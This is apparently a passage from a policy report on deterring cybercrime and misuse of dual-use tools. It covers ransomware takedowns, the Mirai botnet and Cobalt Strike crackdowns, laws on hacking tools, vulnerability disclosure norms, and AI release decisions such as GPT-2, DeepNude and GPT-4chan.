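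Other events also contributed to the drop. Two prominent crime forums, XSS and Exploit, had banned LockBitSupp shortly before the police operation, and another criminal had publicly accused him of not paying what he owed. The bans also left him less able to reassure affiliates when the police acted. Still, the drop was so sudden that the operation probably caused most of it.

The damage to LockBit has lasted much longer than the few weeks of calm that followed the booter seizures. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into LockBit's control panels and leaked its database. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, a study of that leak, found that the group was still weakened more than a year after Cronos. But the group has not disappeared, and RansomLook's *Lockbit5* page, which tracks its latest version, recorded 18 new posts in the 30 days to late August 2026.

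A Secureworks researcher told Computer Weekly that some of LockBit's affiliates had moved to other schemes or begun working alone. LockBit had earlier gained affiliates in the same way. When US authorities disrupted a rival, ALPHV (also called BlackCat), in December 2023, LockBit openly invited ALPHV's affiliates to switch. Twenty affiliates joined LockBit that month, about twice the usual rate.

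### Operations against other groups

*What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of police operations against ransomware. It uses the names of 12,250 victims, collected from the leak sites of 134 groups, and covers arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, released decryption tools and seized leak sites. Of 17 groups still posting victims when authorities acted against them, seven stopped, eight carried on and two returned under new names. Those that carried on typically listed fewer victims than before.

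Groups most often stopped after police seized their leak site, although nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts interviewed had expected such seizures to be merely symbolic.

The rate of seven in 17 may overstate the effect of police action, because ransomware brands are short-lived anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average strain lasted only 70 days in 2022, down from 265 in 2020. Without a matched set of groups that police left alone, it is unclear how many of the seven would have closed regardless. The study found little displacement, but it could only detect groups that changed their names, not affiliates who moved from a closed group to a rival. Because there are so few cases, the researchers treat the statistical tests as exploratory.

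They recommend frequent small operations over a single large one. Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 developments from July to September 2026 to its tracker of countermeasures, which suggests that practice may be moving that way.

### The forum bans of May 2021

Criminals sometimes restrict ransomware themselves when it attracts too much attention. In May 2021 DarkSide, an affiliate programme, attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried around 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The pipeline was shut for six days and drivers faced shortages. President Biden hinted at action against the gangs. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that DarkSide then announced it was closing because someone had seized its servers and drained the account it used to pay affiliates. According to Flashpoint, the United States denied involvement in the closure.

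XSS, a large Russian-language forum where most of the major gangs recruited, banned ransomware sales, rentals and affiliate programmes on 13 May. Its administrator complained that ransomware was attracting too much "hype". Exploit, its main rival, followed a day later, and a third forum, Raid, did so within hours of Exploit, according to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*. The administrators seem to have acted to protect themselves rather than out of conscience. Forum administrators have often dropped a topic when they feared the police would come after them, as the owner of Hack Forums did with booters in 2016.

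From the start, the ban failed to stop all ransomware advertising on the forums. In July 2021 Flashpoint still ranked Exploit as the top source of ransomware advertising, with XSS also prominent. Some gangs went "private", working with established affiliates and taking new ones by referral. Bisson (2021) reported that LockBit had changed its recruitment methods by September. The ban also didn't drive ransomware criminals off the forums. LockBitSupp kept accounts on XSS and Exploit until shortly before Operation Cronos, and his affiliates discussed the operation on XSS as it happened. He also recruited on another forum, RAMP, which the FBI later seized.

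Recruiting by referral is slower and keeps out strangers, so the bans may have made it harder for newcomers to enter the trade. But attacks did not visibly fall that year. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), an analysis by the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, records 1,403 incidents in 2021, more than in any earlier year. Incidents fell by 14% in 2022, then rose to a new record in 2023.

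### Safe havens

A suspect who stays in Russia has little to fear from a British or American court. Russia's security service raided members of the REvil group in January 2022 and said that the United States had asked for arrests, according to ITPro's *Latest arrest places LockBit firmly in the crosshairs of international cyber police*, but such cooperation has been rare. SecurityWeek reported that in a later phase of Operation Cronos, authorities linked a LockBit affiliate to Evil Corp, a Russian crime group that may also have spied for the Russian government. If it did, the government would have a reason not to arrest its members.

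Sanctions are partly a substitute for arrest. They make it harder for a person to travel, hold money abroad or find partners, and a company may break the law by paying a sanctioned person. But governments often impose them late. Meurs and colleagues found that governments sanctioned members of Conti six months to a year after the group had closed, and a member of Babuk more than a year after that group had closed. One expert told the Australian Computer Society that some young hackers treat being sanctioned as a "badge of honour".

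Diplomacy has not solved the ransomware problem. The Counter Ransomware Initiative has grown to 76 countries and organisations since 2021, but its October 2026 summit ended without a published joint statement (Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso, 2026, *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*).

In Operation Cronos, police could not arrest Khoroshev, but they could seize his servers, damage his reputation and arrest affiliates who lived or travelled within their jurisdiction.

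### Payments and victims since 2023

Two sources give yearly totals for ransom payments. FinCEN adds up the reports that banks and other financial firms file about suspicious transactions. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counts payments to addresses it has linked to ransomware. The last column of the table uses the monitoring service eCrime.ch's count of victims named on leak sites.

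| Year | Payments reported to FinCEN | Incidents reported to FinCEN | Payments traced by Chainalysis | Victims named on leak sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 1,512 | – | – |
| 2024 | $734 million | 1,476 | $892 million | – |
| 2025 | – | – | $820 million | 50% more than in 2024 |

There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. Ransomware.live, another tracker, listed 110 victims over three days in mid-August, which is too short a period to project over a year. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) covers the cases this negotiation firm handled from July to September. It reports a median payment of $400,000 and no payment in nearly 80% of incidents.

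The apparent 8% fall in ransomware payments in 2025 may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more of them. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it for the same reason, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million. Ransomware groups' income has therefore been roughly flat since 2024, while the number of named victims has reached a record.

Leak sites can list more victims even when ransom payments do not rise, because gangs mostly name the victims who refuse to pay. Suppose a group attacks 1,000 companies in each of two years. In the first year, 600 pay and it names the other 400. In the second, 300 pay and it names 700. Its leak site shows 75% more victims in the second year, although the number of attacks has not changed. If the average ransom has also doubled, the group's income is the same. Gangs also repost old victims and copy names from one another,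 as LockBit did, so some of the recorded growth may be false. The number of attacks has probably increased too, because access to networks is cheaper and gangs are targeting more small and medium-sized firms.

### How much of the change is due to policing

The evidence that policing reduced ransom payments is strongest for 2024. FinCEN's total for reported payments fell by a third after the operations against ALPHV and LockBit, while the number of incidents barely changed. Very few of its reports concern victims who refused to pay, so the fall came mainly from smaller ransoms. Over the three years to 2024, incidents involving ALPHV averaged about $1.1 million and those involving LockBit about $715,000, compared with about $320,000 for Akira, the most frequently reported group. If police weakened the two groups that collected the most money, the average ransom should have fallen.

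But companies were also getting better at refusing to pay. Chainalysis credits better incident response and pressure from regulators, as well as law enforcement. It quotes the response firm Arete, which points to better backups and software that detects intruders early. A company that can restore its own files has much less reason to buy a decryption key. Many gangs now steal data without encrypting it, so they can sell only a promise to delete it, and Coveware says most victims refuse that offer.

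These causes overlap. Police contributed to victims' refusals to pay by showing that LockBit kept the data of victims who had paid, and by collecting more than 2,500 decryption keys that they could offer for free. No study has separated the effects, and no unaffected country can serve as a comparison because the same gangs attack everywhere.

There is clearer evidence that ransomware has fragmented into many smaller groups. Chainalysis cites counts of as many as 85 active extortion groups, and no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026. Smaller groups may be less competent, and some use malware so badly written that victims can unlock their files for free. But fragmentation also means that closing one group prevents fewer attacks. If half of a closed group's affiliates give up, closing a group responsible for 30% of attacks would cut attacks by 15%,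 while closing one responsible for 6% would cut them by only 3%. This is one reason police have turned to targeting services and tools that many gangs share, such as hosting companies and the malware used to gain initial access to victims' systems.

Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, distinguish an operation's effect on one group from its effect on ransomware as a whole. Cronos did lasting damage to LockBit and probably helped to hold down total ransom income, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the total number of attacks. Lower ransom income does not necessarily mean less harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year.

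## Copied attack software: Mirai and Cobalt Strike

Police weakened LockBit partly by seizing servers that its affiliates depended on. That is harder to do with a program that anyone can copy and run independently. In 2016, one of Mirai's authors published the source code of the malware, which hijacks household devices. Criminals use pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for testing network security. These two programs are the closest software precedents for AI models whose weights anyone can download. Unlike Mirai, Cobalt Strike has an owner with the money and legal standing to pursue misuse.

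### How Mirai spread

Mirai turned security cameras, video recorders and home routers into a botnet for denial-of-service attacks. Each infected device probed random internet addresses for machines that accepted remote logins over the old Telnet protocol. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If a login worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program installed the malware. Rebooting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so another infected device could soon reinfect it.

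A quirk in the code made these probes easy to recognise. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues used a monitoring network of 4.7 million internet addresses to reconstruct Mirai's growth. It appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 65,000 devices in 20 hours. By September it had 200,000 to 300,000. On 21 September it hit Brian Krebs's website KrebsOnSecurity with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on the site.

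### The release of the source code

On 30 September Paras Jha, one of the three authors, posted the code on Hack Forums, a few weeks before the forum closed its booter section. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) predicted a flood of attacks from new botnets. As a possible motive, it said that malware authors often publish their code when investigators get close, so that they will not be the only people found with it. If that was Jha's reason, the fear of arrest helped spread the malware.

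Other people were soon running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure, although they could not show that each belonged to a different person. By mid-October newer clusters had overtaken the original botnet. On 21 October one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. That cluster was the largest by one measure, yet its code showed no sign of further development, so running a powerful botnet evidently did not require much programming.

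Other operators did change the code. Between November and February the researchers found 48 new sets of usernames and passwords. In late November a variant that exploited a flaw in home routers helped push the number of infected devices to a peak of 600,000, at least twice the level before the release.

### Prosecution and work for the FBI

Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, all in their early twenties, pleaded guilty in December 2017. In September 2018 a federal judge in Alaska sentenced each to five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime*. They also had to keep helping the FBI.

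Mirai's creators had already spent well over 1,000 hours helping the government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Motion for Downward Departure Pursuant to U.S.S.G. § 5K1.1* (2018), which asked the court to cut their sentences by 85%. They wrote software for investigators, traced networks of hijacked devices and offered to meet suspects and record them secretly. After a powerful new attack method emerged in March 2018, they helped identify the servers that attackers were abusing. Prosecutors said that attacks using the method became practically useless within weeks.

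The motion also partly credits the three men with "significantly fewer" large or targeted attacks over Christmas 2017. It gives no figures, and prosecutors were arguing for leniency. Vu and colleagues found that booter attacks sometimes dip at Christmas anyway.

This cooperation may be the most useful result of the prosecution, but it is not deterrence. It shows what investigators can gain from an offender with rare skills, and a long prison term might have prevented much of it.

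### Mirai's descendants up to 2026

The convictions had no effect on the copies. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) examines four variants, Satori, Moobot, Mukashi and Sonic, which different people launched using the same source code. They differ mainly in the devices they target and the flaws they exploit. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) measured two other descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for eight months and concluded that researchers could no longer treat any one botnet of household devices as typical. A defence designed for one variant may therefore miss another.

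Aisuru, a botnet that KrebsOnSecurity (2025) traces to the leaked Mirai code, was far larger than the original. Yoachimik and Pacheco (2025) estimated in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* that it had infected one to four million devices. In October 2025 it produced nearly 30 terabits of traffic per second, almost 50 times the flood that hit Krebs's site in 2016. But Mirai variants launched just under 2% of network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2025, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare’s Q3 2025 DDoS Threat Report* (2025).

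In March 2026 American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Aisuru and three other botnets, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people suspected of running them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says the four had together hijacked more than three million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old suspected of building and operating KimWolf, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

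The largest attacks became more frequent immediately after the seizures. Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, counts those above one terabit per second. Figures in its half-year report imply about 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second, which Cloudflare (2026) describes as a more than sixfold increase. The count then dropped to 251 in the third quarter, still nearly twice the first-quarter figure. Cloudflare suggests that the drop may reflect the police action, but this leaves the earlier surge unexplained. Rival operators may have taken over devices that the seizures had freed, although these counts cannot show whether they did.

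Smaller attacks increased too. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier, and most were short, weak attacks, the kind booters sell. This conflicts with Woollacott's report that the number of attacks was falling. Cloudflare sees only attacks on its own network, so its count also depends on who its customers are.

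New descendants of Mirai continue to appear. Tengu, reported in July 2026, still spreads by guessing Telnet passwords. Unlike the original Mirai, it can survive a reboot, and if someone shuts down its main process, it can trigger a reboot to restart itself, according to SC Media's *New Tengu botnet uses hardware watchdog for advanced persistence* (2026). A month later, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described another descendant, which turns infected devices into relays that hide where a criminal's traffic comes from. Aisuru's operators had moved into the same business in October 2025. KrebsOnSecurity called it more lucrative and less conspicuous than denial-of-service attacks. Counts of attacks miss this kind of displacement because the devices remain hijacked even when the attacks stop.

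### What the Mirai prosecutions deterred

There is little sign that punishing Mirai's creators discouraged other people from using their code. Even after the code was published, Mirai creators Jha and Norman ran another botnet, made up of more than 100,000 devices, for advertising fraud between December 2016 and February 2017. Kenneth Schuchman, who operated later botnets, continued after his arrest in August 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2020).

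Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell after a Mirai sentencing in October 2018, though the fall may have had other causes. In that case, a New Jersey court sentenced Jha for attacks on Rutgers University. The Alaska sentences a month earlier, in a separate case, had no comparable effect.

The threat of arrest seems to influence which targets operators choose, even when it doesn't make them give up crime. US prosecutors say the people behind Rapper Bot, a large botnet that police disrupted in August 2025, deliberately never attacked KrebsOnSecurity, to avoid police attention. According to Cybersecurity Help's *New Aisuru IoT botnet behind record-breaking DDoS attacks*, Aisuru avoided government, military and police networks. But the Justice Department alleges that the infrastructure it seized in March 2026 had been used against Defense Department addresses, so any restraint may have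 been limited.

Technical defences have a better-documented effect. The number of infected devices fell from a peak of 600,000 to about 100,000 by late February 2017, nine months before Mirai's creators pleaded guilty. Antonakakis and colleagues link part of this fall to Deutsche Telekom, which quickly patched its customers' routers. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network, the worst affected in September 2016, fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the company intervened. Such measures are mainly prevention, and at most deterrence by denial, because a patched router resists attackers whether or not they have considered the law.

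Law can help by requiring manufacturers to sell safer devices. Britain has banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024. The ban does not fix devices already in people's homes, and newer Mirai variants also exploit software flaws, but it makes one of Mirai's original methods less useful without police having to find any operators.

### Cobalt Strike and its pirated copies

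Cobalt Strike is a dual-use tool, meaning it has both lawful and criminal uses. Security testers, hired by companies to imitate intruders, use it to control computers they have entered. They install a small program on the computer, which contacts their server for instructions. Criminals want the same functions for ransomware. The product dates from 2012. Its present owner, Fortra, bought it in 2020 and vets customers, but The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that criminals get pirated and unlicensed versions from illegal marketplaces. The National Crime Agency (2024) said these copies let people with little or no technical expertise launch damaging attacks.

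In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares information about threats to healthcare, obtained an order from a federal court in New York that let them disrupt servers and domains criminals were using with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. The case relied partly on copyright, since the copies infringed Fortra's rights and abused Microsoft's code. The companies could act without any hacker being identified or convicted. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* describes the case as a change from the company's earlier method of going after the control servers of one malware family at a time.

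Police joined the effort in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, a week of action led by Britain's National Crime Agency. They gave hosting providers in 27 countries a list of 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use. By the end of the week providers had taken down 593 of them, or 86%, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). This measures how well the providers cooperated, but not how many criminals lost access for long, because an operator who still has the software can install it on another server.

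Fortra later reported a more lasting change. Its *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* says that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% over two years, and that the partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. ITPro specifies that the 80% refers to copies observed daily. Both ITPro and The Record attribute the figure to Fortra, so neither independently confirms it.

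Fortra is best placed to track its own product, but it also has a commercial interest in showing that criminals no longer favour it. The count includes only copies that investigators detect, so if criminals hid their servers better after the court order, the count would fall faster than actual use. Some of the decline is probably real, given the steady closures, but 80% is the company's estimate and not a measured effect of the crackdown. There is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

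### Switching to other tools

Microsoft reported in August 2022, seven months before the court order, that criminals and state-backed hackers were adopting Sliver, a free program with similar functions. One reason was that defenders had become better at detecting Cobalt Strike. The crackdown may therefore have accelerated a change that was already under way, so a before-and-after comparison could overstate its effect.

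Suppose attackers ran 1,000 pirated Cobalt Strike servers and 200 Sliver servers before the crackdown, and 200 and 700 afterwards. Cobalt Strike use would have fallen by 80%, but the total number of servers by only 25%, from 1,200 to 900. Fortra's figure covers only Cobalt Strike. Sliver's open-source licence lets anyone copy it, so its developers could not bring the same copyright case against people who use it for crime.

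The ransomware figures for 2024 and 2025 show no sign of a large overall effect. If pirated Cobalt Strike had been essential to ransomware attacks, an 80% fall in its use should have reduced them noticeably. Still, making criminals change tools has some value, because they have to learn the new one and may make mistakes that defenders can detect.

The crackdown had some success because a copy of Cobalt Strike needs a server that its victims' machines can reach, and investigators can find that server. Mirai's variants have the same weakness, which is why police could disrupt Aisuru without removing the source code from circulation.

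### Laws against making and supplying hacking tools

Many countries also punish people who make or supply the tools for an attack, even if someone else carries it out. Deciding which tools count is difficult because a password cracker works the same way for a security tester and a thief. Three important laws handle this differently.

| Law | Tools covered | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any program or data | Intent that someone use it for an offence or, for a supplier, belief that this is likely |
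| German criminal code, section 202c | Programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data, and access codes | Intent to prepare such an offence |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, and access codes | Intent that someone use it for an offence |

The British law depends most heavily on the defendant's state of mind. Section 3A, under the heading *Computer misuse offences*, covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an article intending it to be used for an offence, supplies one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way, or obtains one intending to use it for an offence. A programmer who writes a scanner for her own tests commits no crime, but she may commit one if she publishes it believing that criminals will probably use it.

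The German and European texts base the offence on the tool's purpose, as does the offence that Britain drew up for AI tools that make images of child sexual abuse. Article 6 of the Convention explicitly excludes liability for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. Countries can also opt out of much of the article, as long as they still criminalise supplying passwords and other access codes.

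Prosecutors do use section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act. The teenager who ran Titanium Stresser pleaded guilty to supplying an article for use in computer misuse, among other offences. But charges under any part of the act are rare. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) counted 422 prosecutions over a decade, and only some of those can have been under section 3A. A criminal who sells malware under a pseudonym therefore has little reason to fear the charge.

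### The chilling effect on research

Security researchers object that these laws may deter them instead of criminals. Testers need to share attack code to check whether a defence works, and anyone who publishes it knows that some readers may misuse it. In Becker's terms, a researcher with a career and a reputation has far more to lose than an anonymous criminal abroad, so even a tiny chance of prosecution could stop the researcher from publishing without stopping the criminal.

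There was some evidence that section 202c discouraged security research in Germany when it took effect in 2007. The lead developer of KisMAC, a program for finding and testing wireless networks, left the project and blamed the new law. Abandoned projects usually leave no record, so nobody knows how much research the law prevented.

The main reply is that courts and prosecutors have read these offences narrowly. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints from people who worked with such tools. It held that the offence covers a program only if someone developed or altered it with a criminal purpose and that purpose is outwardly visible; being suitable for crime is not enough. Under British guidance, prosecutors should recognise the legitimate security industry and consider whether a tool is widely used for lawful purposes and whether its author shared it with a vetted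 group or posted it openly.

This answers the objection better in Germany than in Britain, because the German ruling excludes ordinary dual-use tools from the offence, while British researchers still depend partly on prosecutors' judgement about what a supplier believed. It also leaves out the laws on unauthorised access, which probably pose the greater risk to researchers. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a German programmer €3,000 for accessing a company's database with a password he had found in its software, even though he had exposed a flaw that put customers' data at risk. The ruling on hacking tools did not protect him because the charge was unauthorised access.

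## Professional norms among security researchers and AI developers

Laws on hacking tools leave many decisions to the people who find flaws in software. A researcher who finds a way to break into a popular product can report it to the maker, publish it, sell it or use it. In surveys, most researchers say they report flaws to the maker, although few expect payment and many worry about being sued. AI developers face a similar choice when they build a model or make a discovery that others could misuse, but their norms are newer and less settled.

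### How coordinated disclosure arose

In the 1980s hackers traded ways to break into computers on electronic bulletin boards and in secret groups. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security*, this changed in the mid-1990s, when a wave of arrests and hostile press coverage led some hackers to start telling software companies about flaws. The companies often dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". Some hackers responded with "full disclosure", publishing the details on mailing lists so that administrators could protect themselves and the companies would have to act. One group released Back Orifice, a program that let even unskilled people control Windows computers remotely.

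Full disclosure also helped attackers, and a compromise gradually emerged. In June 2000 a researcher using the name rain forest puppy posted *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), partly because companies kept complaining that they had no chance to fix flaws before publication. The researcher promised to follow the policy but did not ask anyone else to. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a history of such policies, records that the policy's second version gave companies five working days to respond.

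That October CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day limit. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC still publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days even if no patch exists, with exceptions for unusual cases. Some people wanted less delay. Government Technology reported at the time that the security company SecurityFocus often published working attack code while it was still trying to reach the software's maker.

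Under the custom now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker or to a coordinating body, answers questions, and keeps the details secret until there is a fix or a deadline passes. The maker investigates, keeps the finder informed and agrees with them on when to publish. The deadline gives the finder some leverage, because a company that ignores the report can expect bad publicity.

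Self-interest as well as conscience helped the custom spread. By the early 2000s companies were competing to hire hackers, who could earn a good salary for work they enjoyed without risking prison. In Becker's terms, their skills had begun to earn more in lawful work than in crime. Some hackers instead joined an "anti-security" movement, which argued that only the underground should know about flaws. Its members broke into the computers of so many security professionals that the victims came to see being hacked as a rite of passage.

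### Compliance, payment and legal protection

The best-known evidence on compliance comes from a 2016 survey of 414 researchers, organised by a group that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had convened. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that 92% generally coordinated disclosure with the software's maker or a third party, while 4% usually went straight to the public and 4% usually told nobody. More than a quarter had at some point published a flaw because the maker missed a deadline, which many disclosure policies allow. Makers were less reliable, since almost all the researchers expected to hear when a flaw had been fixed but only 58% had.

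The organisers warned that people who volunteered for the survey probably already knew about disclosure. People who sell flaws to criminals had little reason to take part. The 92% therefore applies to people who consider themselves security researchers, and is weak evidence of what share of all discovered flaws reach the maker.

Money seems to be a secondary reason for reporting flaws. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser as early as 1995, but only 15% of the researchers in the survey expected payment, compared with 70% who expected regular communication. Payment may still influence which products researchers choose to examine; the survey did not cover this.

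Fear of legal action is a bigger obstacle. Three in five researchers gave it as a reason they might not work with a company. Since then, some companies have promised not to sue people who follow their disclosure rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith researchers, but this policy does not change the law or stop a company from suing. In 2023 Belgium gave researchers conditional legal protection.

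Legal threats were still common in a survey that closed in January 2026. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 researchers and 22 journalists, and 52% of the researchers had received at least one threat. Among all respondents who had been threatened, 63% did not retract or change their work, but 44% of all respondents said fear of threats had affected what they did. The survey recruited volunteers through newsletters and social media, so these figures may not apply to the whole profession, but they suggest that the law still discourages some people who are trying to help.

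### AI and shorter deadlines

A long deadline is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding it each week, they have about a 12% chance of finding it within 13 weeks. At 5% a week, the chance is about 49%, and a four-week deadline would reduce it to 19%.

AI has raised the risk that attackers will exploit software flaws before users install a fix. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and 30 more to distribute the patch before disclosing it. Silvanovich wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Arghire reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026)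 that the team will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes a similar change, shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the new limits take effect in 2027 and attributes them to the greater chance that others will find the same flaw.

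Software makers may struggle to keep up with the flaws being disclosed. Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that a series of outages suggested rushed patches were breaking systems. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos had already found, in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025), that coordination was difficult when a flaw affected many organisations. OpenAI has responded with a five-stage plan in which the software's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026). Researchers are keeping the disclosure norm but changing its terms, and it will protect users less if makers cannot meet the new deadlines.

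### Testing the ACM code of ethics

Professional bodies also try to influence conduct through written codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing professionals, adopted its first code in 1972 and updated it in 2018. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code affected people's decisions.

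The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 workplace dilemmas, on matters such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. For each, they chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

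Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

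The code may still have an effect, because the samples were small enough to miss moderate differences. In the dilemma about user data, for example, 28% of the students who saw the code chose one option, compared with 44% of those who did not see it, but even this gap was not statistically significant. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to a general appeal. It also measured what people said they would do about ordinary problems at work, which does not directly show whether a profession's customs stop its members from committing crimes.

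Familiarity with the Volkswagen case may have mattered more than the code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. The researchers suggest that well-known examples could influence developers more than abstract principles. But they did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

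Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. It was modelled on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no effect. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields that found fewer unethical choices when a code was present, so the wider evidence is mixed. They also cite a 1996 study of information systems staff, in which codes did little to discourage abuses such as hacking and writing viruses. Staff members' tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect.

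Denying responsibility may be especially easy in AI, where different people supply the data, train the model and build the product. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on how computer science students choose jobs, cites earlier research in which engineers saw AI's harms as too remote from their own part of the work. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the ACM result to the many ethical guidelines published by AI organisations, and cites other studies that found guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions.

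### GPT-2 and staged release

AI developers have also tried holding back the technology itself. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. It published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

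In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a version of the same size, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing. They argued that because replication was so easy, a public copy would help researchers more than abusers. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to release his own attempt but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

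The lack of observed misuse could mean that the delay worked, or that the danger was smaller than OpenAI thought. The full model's release caused no obvious disaster, which favours the second explanation, although machine-written spam is hard to detect. Any protection from the delay was bound to weaken as computing became cheaper. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a model of the same size for $672.

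Developers still use staged release. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot, which releases open-weight models, instead removed cyberattack material from one model's training data.

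### DeepNude and GPT-4chan

DeepNude was an early app for making sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images of real people made with AI without their consent. It turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous developer sold the full version for $50. In June 2019, a day after the news site Motherboard reported on the app, the developer withdrew it and said people were too likely to misuse it.

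The withdrawal came too late to remove the software. Buyers already had copies, and other programmers posted versions of the code. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed several of these versions in July. In 2020 Sensity, a company that tracked deepfakes, reported on a Telegram bot that was apparently based on DeepNude. Its users had made and publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women and girls.

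GPT-4chan provoked a more organised response. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained an existing open-weight model on more than three million threads from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. Bots running the model posted over 30,000 messages on the board without revealing that they were bots. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which soon blocked downloads of it.

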